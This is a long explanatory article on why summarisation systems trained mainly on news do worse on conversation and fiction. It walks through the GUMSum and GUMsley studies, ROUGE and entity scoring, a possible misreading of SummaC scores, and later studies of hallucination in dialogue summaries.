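# News-trained language models on conversation and fiction, and what they show about reliability outside the training distribution

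## What do genre, register and distribution shift mean?

Automatic summarisation uses computers to shorten a text while keeping its most important information. News has long dominated the field. *The State and Fate of Summarization Datasets* (Dahan and Stanovsky, 2024) surveyed 133 collections of texts with summaries and found that about half draw on news articles. Systems trained to summarise news do markedly worse on conversations and short stories. Some studies report a similar pattern in large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, even though these are trained on far more than news. This is an example of a general problem in machine learning. A system can do well on the kind of data it learned from and badly on other kinds, and testing it only on familiar data will not reveal the weakness.

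### How a language model comes to summarise

A language model is a program that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building the model, it makes predictions across a very large collection of text. After each batch, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The training mix is the proportions of news, fiction, forum posts, code and other kinds of text in the collection.

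Fine-tuning is further training on examples of one task or one kind of text. In *GUMSum*, Liu and Zeldes (2023) fine-tuned BRIO, a summariser already trained on BBC news articles paired with one-sentence summaries, on only 165 documents from twelve genres, including conversation and fiction. In zero-shot prompting, the user states the task without giving worked examples, and the model gets no further training. Liu and Zeldes did this with a version of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, by placing a one-line request for a one-sentence summary after each text.

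The difference matters for any claim that a model was "trained on news". The claim is literally true of BRIO's summarisation examples, but for a prompted general-purpose model it is a claim about the training mix, which developers seldom publish in full.

### Genre and register

Suppose a pipe bursts under a town library. Three invented passages describe this event. In the conversation, a slash marks a change of speaker.

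| News report | Conversation | Short story |
|---|---|---|
| HARWICK – A burst pipe flooded the basement of Harwick Library on Monday night and ruined about 4,000 books, the town council said. Librarian Ruth Amsel found the damage early on Tuesday. The library will stay closed until April. | You went down there? / Yeah, it was up to, like, here on me. / Oh no. / And I'd told him, didn't I? I said get that looked at. / You did. / So we're shut till April, I suppose. / What about the maps? / Don't. I can't even think about it. | The water had found the stairs before Ruth did. She stood on the last dry step, keys still in her hand, and watched an atlas turn slowly, face down, under the lamp. Her father had taught her to read from that atlas. Upstairs the telephone began to ring, and she let it. |

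The first sentence of the news report gives the place, the time, the cause and the loss. The two people in the conversation never name the library, the pipe or each other, because they both know what "there", "him" and "that" refer to. The story never mentions a pipe, and the loss that matters in it is a single atlas.

Linguists have two words for these differences, register and genre. In *Register, Genre, and Style*, Biber and Conrad define a register as a variety of language that goes with a particular situation of use. They describe a register by setting out the situation, then the linguistic features common throughout the texts, then the reasons those features suit the situation. People in conversation address each other directly, so they often say "I" and "you" and ask questions. The invented conversation has nine first- and second-person pronouns in 47 words, and three questions. The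 news report has no such pronouns or questions, since a reporter has no particular reader to address and her own feelings are normally irrelevant.

Registers differ in how often a feature appears, and only rarely in whether it appears at all. In *Register as a predictor of linguistic variation*, Biber (2012) compared clauses in which "that" is optional, as in "I thought (that) you did it", using 1,000 from each of several registers. Speakers in conversation left "that" out 86% of the time, and newspaper writers 27%. The possessive 's, as in "the library's basement", occurs about 800 times per million words in conversation and about 9,000 in newspapers.

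In Biber and Conrad's usage, genre concerns the conventional structure of a complete text, and a genre marker may occur only once. *Corpus Similarity Measures Remain Robust Across Diverse Languages* (2022) gives two examples, the place name that opens a news report and the greeting at the top of an email. Scholars do not agree on how to separate genre from register, according to *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021), which treats as genres the categories that a culture recognises, such as novels, poems and technical manuals. Many authors in computing research use the two words interchangeably, according to Argamon (2019) in *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis*.

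In the simplest workable usage, a genre is a recognised kind of text, such as a news report, a conversation or a short story, and a register is the way people use language in a given situation. A text in one genre can use the register typical of another. For example, a short story told wholly in dialogue has much of the register of conversation, but it still has a plot and invented people, and a summary has to treat it as fiction.

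### Why news became the default

Language research had settled on news text before anyone was training neural networks to summarise. Between 1989 and 1992, a team at the University of Pennsylvania built the Penn Treebank, a collection of over 4.5 million words of American English. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, 1993) describes how software proposed a part of speech for every word and people corrected it. More than half of the text is also marked for sentence structure. About three-fifths of the words came from the newswire of Dow Jones, publisher of the *Wall Street Journal*, and the *Journal* portion became the standard material for training and testing programs that analyse grammar.

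Plank (2016), in *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP*, attributes newswire's status as the standard kind of text mostly to historical coincidence and availability. She suggests that if the field had started a decade before she wrote, social media might have counted as normal and newspaper headlines as odd. Newswire is also easier to process, because journalists are trained writers who make few errors and follow a codified norm.

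Summarisation researchers had their own reason to use news, which was that news websites already published summaries with their articles. Training a summarisation system takes a very large number of texts paired with summaries, and these are slow and expensive to write by hand. The collections commissioned in the early 2000s by the Document Understanding Conferences, a series of US evaluations, were of high quality but covered only a few hundred articles. For *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) gathered 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the *Daily Mail*, both of which printed bullet-point summaries with their articles. They made reading tests by blanking out one name in a bullet point and asking a model to supply it. A year later, *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond* (2016) joined the bullet points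 in their original order, turning the reading tests into the summarisation dataset now known as CNN/DailyMail.

Other researchers used the same method. For the XSum dataset, Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2019), in *What is this Article about?*, collected 226,711 BBC articles and used the introductory sentence of each, usually written by the article's author, as its summary. Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *NEWSROOM*, collected 1.3 million article-summary pairs from the archived pages of 38 publishers, using the short descriptions that editors write for search engines and social media as the summaries.

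Ready-made summaries can be poor training data. Dahan and Stanovsky cite a manual check of two one-sentence news datasets, including XSum, which found that about half of the samples were incomplete or contained people, things or ideas that appear nowhere else in the article. This can happen in XSum because the dataset removes the introduction from a BBC article and uses it as the summary, and the introduction may give a fact that the rest of the article never repeats. A model trained on such pairs in effect learns that a summary may contain things its source does not. News articles also put the most important information first, so a program that copies the opening sentences often scores well, and a model can learn to do the same (lead bias).

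Dialogue is now the second most common source of summarisation datasets in Dahan and Stanovsky's survey, although outside English more than 70% of datasets still consist of news. Pretraining collections, by contrast, come mainly from the web. In *Beyond the English Web*, Repo, Skantsi and colleagues (2021) report the registers of 48,452 English web pages that annotators had labelled by hand. Narrative, which includes news reports, made up 36%, interactive discussion just under 7% and spoken language 1.2%. The web-crawled collections that developers use for pretraining have no such labels, so the share of conversation in a given model's training data usually has to be estimated. Pretraining on news alone also worked poorly in *Register Always Matters* (2025), where the news-only model was among the weakest of the single-register models compared.

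### Training distribution and distribution shift

A model's training distribution is the range of inputs it was trained on and how often each kind occurred. An input is out of distribution if it is absent from that range or very rare in it. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data people use it on. How often a kind of input occurs matters as much as whether it occurs at all. Plank quotes a finding that commands occur about a hundred times more often in a collection of English web text than in newswire, so newswire training data includes sentences like "get that looked at", but very few of them.

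In her own experiment, Plank trained programs on the *Wall Street Journal* to label each word as a noun, verb and so on. The best version labelled 97.85% of words correctly on unseen *Journal* text and 92.20% on emails. Its accuracy was 67.16% on one sample of Twitter posts and 92.26% on another. More than half of the words in the first Twitter sample had never occurred in the training data, against 28% in the second. Twitter posts therefore do not form a single distribution, and presumably conversation and fiction don't either. Unknown words explain only part of the variation in accuracy. Once Plank set aside the first Twitter sample and some tests in foreign languages, the share of unknown words was no longer significantly related to accuracy.

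A little notation separates two kinds of shift. Write *x* for an input and *y* for the right output. The data then follow a joint distribution that splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

The first factor describes which inputs occur, and the second describes which output is right for a given input. Statisticians call a change in p(x) alone covariate shift. Plank's word-labelling task comes close to this, because "library" is a noun in both newspapers and tweets. A change in p(y | x), which means that the same input now calls for a different answer, is usually called concept shift. Summarisation offers a clear example within news. CNN/DailyMail and XSum both use ordinary news articles, but the right answer in the first is a set of bullet points averaging 46 words for CNN and 55 for the *Daily Mail*, and in the second a single sentence averaging 23. A model trained on one will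 give answers that count as wrong on the other, even when it interprets the articles correctly.

The move from news to conversation or fiction changes both factors together. A good summary of a court report gives the charge, the verdict, the sentence and the names, while a good summary of a quarrel says what set it off, what each person wanted and whether they reconciled; the date and address hardly matter. Liu and Zeldes had to spell out such differences for the people who wrote their summaries. The summary of a biography should say what the person is known for, and when and where they lived. A video diary should be summarized as a series of events in order. Fiction should be retold as if it were literally true, with an unnamed hero called "the protagonist".

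The second kind of shift is, in principle, partly an artefact of the notation. A quarrel can be recognised from the text, so one fixed rule that includes "for a quarrel, report the grievance" could cover every genre, and then only the inputs would have changed. But a model that has seen only news has had no examples from which to learn that part of the rule. The distinction is still useful for diagnosis. A model that loses track of who "him" is has trouble with the input. If it follows the quarrel but reports the street it took place in, it is selecting the wrong content for a summary, and an instruction might be enough to correct that.

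### How researchers score a summary

Most automatic scores compare a system's summary with a reference summary written by a person. The most common family of scores is ROUGE. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the two summaries share, ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of adjacent words they share, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both contain in the same order. The reference for the library report is "A burst pipe flooded Harwick Library and ruined many books", which has ten words.

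| System summary | Words in common | ROUGE-1 (F1) | True to the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A burst pipe flooded Harwick Library on Monday night. | 6 of 9 | 0.63 | Yes |
| Water from broken plumbing destroyed thousands of volumes in the town's public collection. | 0 of 13 | 0.00 | Yes |
| A burst pipe flooded Harwick Library and ruined many computers. | 9 of 10 | 0.90 | No |

For the first summary, precision is the share of its words that appear in the reference, 6/9 or 0.67. Recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the summary, 6/10 or 0.60. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.63. The second summary is accurate but scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference, while the third is false and has the highest score.

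These are extreme cases, and averages over many texts are more informative than single scores. Still, even human summaries of the same text score low against each other. When Liu and Zeldes had a second group of people summarise 24 documents under the same guidelines, the new summaries scored 38.9 out of 100 on ROUGE-1 against the first set, even though the guidelines told writers to avoid replacing the text's words with synonyms. Using several reference summaries per text would reduce the problem, and Grusky and colleagues point out that ROUGE was designed for that, but CNN/DailyMail, XSum and Newsroom supply only one per text.

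Entity scores apply the same arithmetic to the people, places and things that a summary mentions. The salient entities of a text are those that a good summary would mention. In the reference above, they are the pipe, the library and the books. Suppose a system writes "Librarian Ruth Amsel found ruined books in the basement of Harwick Library". It mentions four entities (Amsel, the books, the basement and the library), and two of them are salient. Entity precision is 2/4, entity recall is 2/3, and F1 is 0.57. Rewording doesn't lower the score as long as the scorer recognises "volumes" and "books" as the same thing. But the score doesn't depend on what the summary says about the entities, so "Harwick Library's books flooded a pipe" would get an F1 of 1.

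Faithfulness, a separate property, is the degree to which the source text supports everything in the summary. A person or another model has to judge it by comparing the summary with the source, not with the reference. Content that the source doesn't support is hallucination, even if it is true. For example, one text in Liu and Zeldes's collection is an online discussion of a Zack Snyder film about Batman and Superman. The participants never give the title, so the summary doesn't either, even though the title is obvious.

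ROUGE scores need particular caution when compared between genres. Narayan and colleagues found that only about 17% of the words in the CNN and *Daily Mail* reference summaries are missing from the articles, so a system that copies from an article will match many words in its summary. A reference summary of the library conversation might read, "Someone who had warned a man about a fault says their workplace will probably stay closed until April." Of its 18 words, only "about" and "April" occur in the transcript. A system could understand the conversation perfectly, summarise it in its own words, and still score far lower on ROUGE than it would by copying the top of a news story.

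## How did news-trained summarisers and GPT-4 do on conversation and fiction?

The claim that news-trained summarisers and large language models do badly on conversation and fiction comes from two studies at Georgetown University. *GUMSum* (Liu and Zeldes, 2023) tested GPT-3 and two summarisers trained on BBC news. *GUMsley* (Lin and Zeldes, 2024) tested GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, and checked whether each summary mentioned the right people, places and things. The results support the claim well for the news-trained summarisers, less firmly for GPT-4 on conversation, and only weakly for GPT-4 on fiction.

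### The documents and the human summaries

Both studies use the same 213 English documents, about 204,000 tokens, from the Georgetown University Multilayer corpus (GUM). The documents include 23 news stories, 14 conversations and 19 pieces of fiction. The other nine genres are interviews, biographies, academic writing, textbooks, travel guides, how-to guides, speeches, vlogs and Reddit discussions. The longest document has 1,878 tokens, so the fiction consists of short pieces and excerpts.

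About 20 people, most of them students on a computational linguistics course, wrote the reference summaries, and a teaching assistant and the instructor checked each one. A summary had to be a single sentence of at most 380 characters that could replace reading the text. It had to give the participants, time, place and manner of events, and could not add anything that wasn't in the text. In Liu and Zeldes's example of a bank robbery, "Bank robbers plundered a vault and escaped" fails because it gives no time or place. A version in which the police never catch the robbers also breaks the rules, since the text doesn't mention police.

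These rules produce long sentences. The summaries average 50 tokens, about twice the length of the BBC introductions in XSum. But the same rules apply to every genre, so comparing genres is fairer here than it is across datasets whose summaries came from different websites.

### How BRIO and CTRLSum work

Ordinary training for a summariser raises the probability of the reference summary and makes no distinction between a near miss and a hopeless attempt. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *BRIO*, added a way to learn that distinction. Their method has a model write several candidate summaries of an article and ranks them by ROUGE against the reference. It then penalises the model for giving a worse candidate too high a probability compared with a better one:

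loss = reference loss + γ · Σ max(0, f(S_j) − f(S_i) + λ_ij)

Here S_i is a candidate with a higher ROUGE score than S_j, and f is the model's length-adjusted log-probability for a summary. The margin λ_ij grows with the gap between their ranks, and γ sets the weight of the whole term. If f(S_i) exceeds f(S_j) by at least the margin, the pair adds nothing to the loss.

BRIO reached a ROUGE-1 score of 49.1 on XSum, a record at the time. Both Georgetown studies used the version of BRIO fine-tuned on XSum, which started from PEGASUS, a model already pretrained on a much larger collection of text. The fine-tuning trained it to score summaries higher when they share words with BBC introductions.

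CTRLSum takes a list of keywords along with the text. He, Kryściński and colleagues (*CTRLsum*, 2020) trained it with keywords drawn from the words an article shares with its reference summary, so it learned to build summaries around the keywords it received. A basketball fan can enter one player's name and get a summary of that player's matches. When the user enters nothing, a second program chooses the keywords. The team worked with CNN/DailyMail news, scientific papers and patents. Only the GUMsley study tested CTRLSum on the Georgetown documents.

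### What GUMSum found

Liu and Zeldes compared BRIO with SimCLS, another summariser trained on XSum, and with GPT-3. They generated three GPT-3 summaries of each text and kept the one with the middle ROUGE score. They also fine-tuned BRIO on 165 of the documents, used 24 more to choose the best version, and tested it on the remaining 24, two from each genre. The table gives ROUGE-1 and BLEURT, a score from a model trained to judge similarity of meaning.

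| Summary by | ROUGE-1 | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLS | 23.1 | 31.9 |
| BRIO | 27.8 | 36.3 |
| GPT-3 | 31.1 | 42.2 |
| BRIO, fine-tuned on 165 documents | 37.3 | 44.3 |
| A second human | 38.9 | 50.2 |

After fine-tuning on so few documents, BRIO outperformed GPT-3 and almost matched a person on ROUGE-1. It improved most on genres unlike XSum, including conversations, travel guides and how-to guides. Liu and Zeldes infer that the training data itself is a major problem for such systems.

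Part of the gain probably has little to do with genre. The 165 examples also taught BRIO to write longer sentences with many participants, times and places, which would have raised its score on news too. GPT-3 was not trained to do this, and its summaries averaged 138 characters against 272 for the human ones, which limits how many of the reference's words they can match. BLEURT is also a fairer test than ROUGE, because BRIO is trained to score well on ROUGE. On BLEURT, the fine-tuned model is only 2 points above GPT-3 and 6 below the second human.

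The second human's summaries varied much less in score by genre than the systems' summaries did, and they scored lowest on news. So the systems' low scores on conversation are not simply due to reference summaries that nobody could match.

Twelve linguistics students, all native English speakers, also judged the summaries. Liu and Zeldes gave each student two documents from different genres. The student summarised each document and then rated the existing summaries, shown in random order. The students preferred the human summary in 83% of cases. They rated 79% of BRIO's summaries and 88% of SimCLS's as very poor substitutes for the text, and 71% of GPT-3's as moderately good substitutes. These percentages are rough because each document had only one judge. The students had also just practised following the same guidelines as the human writers, which may have biased them toward the human summaries.

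The mistakes are more informative than the percentages. BRIO wrongly attributed a speech about New Zealand to John Key, a former prime minister. SimCLS described a short story as a BBC documentary. When summarising a conversation about whether to go to a particular dance class, BRIO began with a stock opening about journalists, which disappeared after fine-tuning. GPT-3 invented nothing as strange, but its summary left out the question the speakers were trying to settle.

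### News, conversation and fiction side by side

In GUMsley, Lin and Zeldes counted an entity as salient if the human summary mentioned it. Only about 7% of the entities in the documents met this test. One of the two authors then identified by hand the entities in every system's summaries of the 24 test documents, since software for this job is unreliable outside news. ROUGE, which needs no manual work, covers all 213 documents. These are the scores when the systems received no help with entities:

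| System | ROUGE-1: news | ROUGE-1: conversation | ROUGE-1: fiction | Entity F1: news | Entity F1: conversation | Entity F1: fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIO | 30.7 | 14.8 | 11.8 | .400 | .284 | .160 |
| CTRLSum | 29.2 | 7.2 | 8.7 | .529 | .333 | .261 |
| GPT-4 | 46.7 | 18.8 | 29.7 | .510 | .378 | .500 |

BRIO's ROUGE score is half as high on conversation as on news, and more than 60% lower on fiction than on news. But its score also fell by 18 points between two sets of news stories, from 49.1 on XSum to 30.7 on GUM's news, and the drop from GUM's news to its fiction was 19 points. Different scoring software may account for some of the first drop. Even so, changing the instructions for what a summary should contain seems to have lowered BRIO's score about as much as changing the genre.

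GPT-4's ROUGE-1 score is lowest on conversation out of the twelve genres, and second lowest on vlogs (25.3), which are also informal speech. Conversation also has the lowest BERTScore, a measure that gives credit for similar meaning in different words, at .59 against .73 for news. On fiction, GPT-4's ROUGE-1 score of 29.7 is close to its scores on academic writing (29.9), travel guides (29.3), Reddit (29.0) and textbooks (28.8). Its scores on news and biography are both above 46, so it is more accurate to call GPT-4 unusually good at those two genres than unusually bad at fiction.

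The entity scores strengthen that reading. GPT-4 did about as well on fiction (.500) as on news (.510), and its best genre was Reddit (.710). Its worst were vlogs (.356), conversation (.378) and academic writing (.389), so the difference between speech and writing doesn't explain the results either.

BRIO's entity scores don't follow that division either. Its lowest score, .099, is on travel guides, which are written and factual, although Lin and Zeldes write that BRIO performs poorly everywhere but especially on conversation and fiction. Its scores on textbooks (.166) and how-to guides (.233) are also lower than on conversation, while those on speeches (.410) and Reddit (.417) are slightly higher than on news. BRIO's ROUGE-1 score was also marginally lower on textbooks than on conversation. BRIO clearly has trouble away from news, but dialogue is not the only cause.

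CTRLSum's entity score on news is a little higher than GPT-4's, but when no salient entities were added to its input, CTRLSum often just copied the document's first sentence, which works well on news. In that setting, 90% of the entities it mentioned on news were salient, although it mentioned only 38% of the salient entities. On fiction, the figures were 33% and 21%. The copying may partly reflect how Lin and Zeldes ran the system. He and colleagues, who designed CTRLSum, describe keywords as a required input, while Lin and Zeldes say only that they added no salient entities in this setting. If the keyword list was empty, CTRLSum was working in a way its designers had not intended.

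### The airsurfer of Frankfurt

One of the short stories is set in a futuristic Frankfurt and addresses its hero as "you". In the human summary, the hero listens to Derya rant about an "airsurfer", a woman they see jump off a bridge. A cloud of flying mites saves her. The hero goes after her and accepts her kiss, which carries a virus that stops the mites from tracking people.

BRIO's summary describes a debut novel by "the German writer and photographer Barbara Hepworth" about one of the world's tallest buildings, the Reichstag in Frankfurt. The real Barbara Hepworth was an English sculptor, and the Reichstag is in Berlin. Frankfurt is the only name in the summary that comes from the story. The sentence resembles the introduction to an arts article, a kind of writing BRIO had learned to produce.

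News-trained summarisers also make errors on news, so fiction doesn't explain all of this. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier study of summarisers trained on XSum, which found that only 20–30% of their summaries of BBC news articles were consistent with the article. The unsupported additions may at least be plausible in a summary of a news story, but on the Frankfurt story they replaced the plot entirely.

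CTRLSum copied the story's opening line, "You're on the 236th-level Kaiserstrasse when you see her," which is faithful but useless as a summary.

GPT-4 recovered most of the plot. Its one-sentence summary includes the jump, the airsurfers, the virus that prevents recognition by the city's drones, and the woman's offer to infect the hero. It turns "you" into a man, which the human summary avoids. It also has the woman fall without anything catching her, whereas in the human summary the mites save her. These errors are much less serious than BRIO's, because a reader of GPT-4's summary would still know roughly what the story is about.

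### What happened when the systems were given the entities

Lin and Zeldes ran CTRLSum and GPT-4 again with a list of entities to include, which BRIO cannot accept. In one version, the list came from human annotations and held the three salient entities that the document mentions most often. In the other, GPT-4 chose the three entities.

| System and source of the list | ROUGE-1: news | ROUGE-1: conversation | ROUGE-1: fiction | Entity F1: news | Entity F1: conversation | Entity F1: fiction |
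|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRLSum, GPT-4's choice | 31.6 | 16.6 | 23.5 | .452 | .413 | .533 |
| CTRLSum, human annotation | 41.1 | 20.1 | 19.4 | .558 | .485 | .538 |
| GPT-4, its own choice | 46.2 | 21.3 | 30.5 | .480 | .513 | .486 |
| GPT-4, human annotation | 47.2 | 24.1 | 30.6 | .537 | .595 | .765 |

With the human list, GPT-4's entity score rose by more than .2 on both conversation and fiction but hardly changed on news. Some of this rise is automatic, because the annotators took the salient entities from the reference summary, so the list contains part of the answer. GPT-4's own choices are a better test because they use only the document. They raised its entity score on conversation from .378 to .513, but lowered it slightly across all twelve genres, from .501 to .490. Lin and Zeldes found that GPT-4 tended to choose people, including some whom the human summaries left out.

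Choosing the wrong entities can't be the whole problem with conversation, because even with the human list, GPT-4's ROUGE-1 score there was about half its score on news. Similar help had brought a modest gain within news in tests by He and colleagues, where entities from the reference summary raised CTRLSum's ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail from 45.7 to 48.8. On the Georgetown documents, the human list raised ROUGE-1 by 11 to 13 points in all three genres, so conversation and fiction stayed about as far behind news as before.

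The Frankfurt story also shows that a summary can include the correct entities and still be wrong. With the human list, CTRLSum produced a summary that mentioned the woman, the bridge, the mites, Derya and the virus but got nearly every relationship wrong. In its version, Derya is an airsurfer who rescues the woman and offers her a virus for tracking the mites. An entity score does not measure such errors. GPT-4 with the same list described the jump but left out the virus and the woman's offer, both of which it had included without the list.

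### A faithfulness table that reads backwards

Lin and Zeldes also report that supplying entities made summaries more faithful. Their numerical evidence is a set of scores from SummaC, an automatic check for unsupported content, but they appear to have read the scale backwards.

SummaC compares each sentence of a summary with each sentence of the source, and uses a language model to estimate how likely the source sentence is to imply the summary sentence. Its simpler version takes the highest estimate for each summary sentence and averages them, so a high score means that the source supports the summary. Laban and colleagues give an example in which the highest estimates for three summary sentences are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, and the source does not support the third sentence. The average is 0.67, and without the third sentence it would be 0.985.

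Lin and Zeldes used a second version, which applies a small trained layer to all the matches instead of taking only the best. In this version, a higher score again means more support. The GitHub user tingofurro's public code for the method, *SummaC*, includes an example about Mars in which deleting an unsupported sentence raises the score from 0.536 to 0.709. Lin and Zeldes, however, describe 0 as full support and 1 as contradiction.

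Their results make sense only if the scores are read in the original direction, with higher scores meaning less hallucination. CTRLSum without entities scores highest, at 0.737, and it often copies a sentence from the source, which can hardly contradict the text it came from. With the human list of entities, CTRLSum's score falls to 0.537 and GPT-4's falls from 0.296 to 0.226, so the table does not support the claim that supplying entities reduced hallucination.

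The table also doesn't show that GPT-4 hallucinated more than CTRLSum. A sentence that condenses a whole story draws on many source sentences, and no single one of them implies it, so the method would give it a low score even if every word were true. On fiction, BRIO scored 0.233 and GPT-4 0.228, although Lin and Zeldes read the outputs and found severe invention in BRIO's summaries and very little in GPT-4's. For these one-sentence summaries, their reading is much better evidence than the table.

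### Two explanations for GPT-4's results

Lin and Zeldes give two explanations for GPT-4's scores that are hard to reconcile. In discussing ROUGE, they write that most of GPT-4's training data is probably similar to news, and that low scores on conversation and fiction show that prompted models are less familiar with spoken genres. In discussing entities, they call its results on fiction and Reddit surprisingly good and suggest that the reason may be the books and web text in the Pile, a public collection that they say GPT models were trained on.

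A model trained mostly on news-like text should do badly on fiction, and one trained on plenty of books should do well. Lin and Zeldes note that OpenAI had not released details of GPT-4's training data, so both explanations are conjectures they made after seeing the scores. Their study provides no firmer basis for the widely repeated idea that GPT-4 struggled because it had learned mainly from news.

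The two kinds of score can disagree for reasons unrelated to the training data. GPT-4 could mention the right characters in a story and still describe what they did in words that aren't in the reference summary. Lin and Zeldes also point out that the fiction contains a lot of dialogue. If dialogue is hard to summarise, the low ROUGE score on fiction may partly reflect difficulty with conversation, but the study does not compare stories with a lot of dialogue to stories with little.

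### How much the comparison can bear

The entity scores are based on two documents per genre. The published fractions for the two test conversations are consistent with a total of 16 salient entities, of which GPT-4 mentioned seven. If two more of the entities it mentioned had matched salient ones, its score would have risen from .378 to .486, close to its score on news. BRIO's gap between news and fiction is wider, but it also depends on only a few entities. The ROUGE results use larger but still small samples of 14 conversations and 19 pieces of fiction.

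The wording of the prompt may have put conversation at a disadvantage. Lin and Zeldes asked GPT-4 to "summarize the following article" whatever the genre, and the word "article" may encourage a summary in the style of a news report. The length limit also affected the gap between genres. When they allowed two or three sentences, GPT-4's ROUGE-1 rose from 18.8 to 22.5 on conversation and fell from 46.7 to 43.6 on news, which cut the gap from 28 points to 21.

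Missing speaker names may also have made conversation harder to summarise. The conversation texts that the annotators received did not show who was speaking, so Lin and Zeldes gave them that information separately. This helped the annotators write summaries that begin, for example, "Miles tells his friends". If the systems received the same unlabelled text, some of their errors on conversation come from missing information that a news story would have supplied.

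The results may also overstate GPT-4's performance. The GUM documents are freely available on GitHub, so Lin and Zeldes could not rule out that GPT-4 was trained on some of them.

Finally, the main comparisons used only one reference summary per document. *GUM-SAGE* (2025), a later study of the same twelve genres, collected summaries from five writers for each document and graded each entity's importance by how many of the summaries mention it. The original outputs could be rescored this way, because *Data and code for EACL 2024 paper GUMsley* contains the human and machine summaries for all 213 documents.

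## How well do current models summarise conversation?

GPT-4's low scores on conversation in GUMsley came from 14 texts and were based mainly on counting shared words. Researchers in several later studies checked summaries of dialogue directly for errors and found that language models released between 2023 and early 2025 often added statements the dialogue did not support. It is less clear how much of this is specific to dialogue, because few of the researchers tested the same models on news in the same way. None of them tested the models in use at the end of 2026, whose error rates may be quite different.

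### Chat summaries compared with news summaries

In *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024) had GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a small open model, summarise short dialogues. Some came from SAMSum, a collection of messenger chats that linguists invented for research, and the rest from DialogSum, a collection of everyday spoken dialogues. Two linguists who work as fact-checkers marked every passage in the summaries that misrepresented the dialogue or had no evidence in it. Over 30% of the summaries contained at least one such passage. Ferracane and colleagues contrast this with a rate below 5% for GPT summaries of news, citing Zhang and colleagues (2023).

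The two figures are not directly comparable. The 30% combines both models, while the rate for GPT-4 alone was about 23%. The news figure is for GPT-3 and comes from a separate study. Ferracane and colleagues did not run their models on news.

Their standard was also strict. In one chat, Greg and Betsy argue about who will collect Johnny from kindergarten, and GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son". The guess is sensible, but the fact-checkers marked it as an error because nobody in the chat says so. Such guesses, which Ferracane and colleagues call circumstantial inferences, made up about 38% of the two language models' errors. If each faulty GPT-4 summary had one error, and 38% of those errors were such guesses, ignoring them would lower GPT-4's rate from 23% to about 14%. That is still well above 5%, even though GPT-4 is a stronger model than GPT-3. A real difference between news and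 chat therefore seems likely, but these figures aren't enough to measure it.

GPT-4 still had a lower error rate than all the older models in the comparison, which other researchers had fine-tuned to summarise dialogue. The best of these was BART, a much smaller model than GPT-4. Alpaca did worse than BART overall.

### The same models on news and conversation

*From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on 500 news articles and 500 conversations from an existing collection. GPT-4o had written all of these texts around lists of specific points, such as a patient rating their symptoms as 7 out of 10, so the researchers knew what a good summary should include.

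Each model received two to ten texts and had to list, as bullet points, everything in them about one subtopic. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then compared the bullets with the original points on that subtopic and judged whether each match was full, partial or absent. The hallucination rate is the share of bullets that match none of the original points. Average rates ranged from about 20% to 45% on news and from 52% to 75% on conversation. Overall, the rate was 20 to 30 percentage points higher on conversation.

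In these figures, a partial match counts as correct. Counting it as wrong would change the news results by less than 5 points but the conversation results by about 30, making the gap much wider.

The term "hallucination" is also misleading here, because a bullet can be true and still count as hallucinated if it is too general, repeats another bullet or belongs to a different subtopic. Belem and colleagues read more than 700 bullets and found that most errors were of these kinds. In the news summaries, outright fabrication made up at most 9% of any model's errors.

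The news articles also contained more relevant points, with an average of 5.2 per pair, compared with 2.0 per pair of conversations. If a model lists six separate points each time, at most two can match in the conversations, so its hallucination rate is at least 67%, while on news it could be as low as 13%. GPT-4o's results are consistent with this, as its rate on conversation was about 71% with two conversations and 56% with four, which contained 4.5 relevant points on average. Part of the gap between news and conversation is therefore probably due to the design of the test.

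A second experiment is easier to interpret. The researchers asked for summaries of subtopics that the texts never discussed, and told the models to write "No insights found" in such cases. On conversation, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a summary anyway 79% of the time. GPT-4o did so in up to 44% of cases. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B made this mistake least often, but still did so in 29% of cases on news. The error rate rose with the number of texts, especially steeply for conversation.

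### Interviews and council meetings

*TOFUEVAL* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) used 100 real dialogues of 800 to 1,200 words each: 50 interviews from the broadcasters CNN and NPR, and 50 city council meetings. A language model proposed three topics for each dialogue, and five models wrote a short summary on each topic. Professional linguists checked every sentence against the transcript. They also sorted the topics into main ones, which were central to the dialogue, and marginal ones, which the speakers explored less thoroughly. The table gives the percentage of summaries with at least one factual error.

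| Model | Interviews, main topic | Interviews, marginal topic | Meetings, main topic | Meetings, marginal topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.2 | 27.2 | 10.9 | 19.8 |
| WizardLM-30B | 35.9 | 48.2 | 31.5 | 44.8 |
| WizardLM-13B | 35.9 | 44.4 | 41.3 | 46.8 |
| WizardLM-7B | 49.6 | 54.8 | 35.6 | 49.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 42.7 | 55.4 | 33.0 | 58.0 |

The error rate per summary depends on length, because a longer summary has more chances to include a mistake. These summaries averaged fewer than three sentences. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised main topics, 8.8% of its sentences were wrong for interviews and 4.4% for meetings.

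Every model made more errors on marginal topics, which the dialogue barely touched on. The models tended to add information from outside the dialogue. GPT-3.5 Turbo did this much less than the others. It more often wrote about something else in the dialogue, and occasionally stated that the speakers had not discussed the topic.

GPT-3.5 Turbo also made more errors on the interviews than on the meetings, although broadcast interviews are closer to news in subject. That familiarity evidently did not make up for whatever made them difficult.

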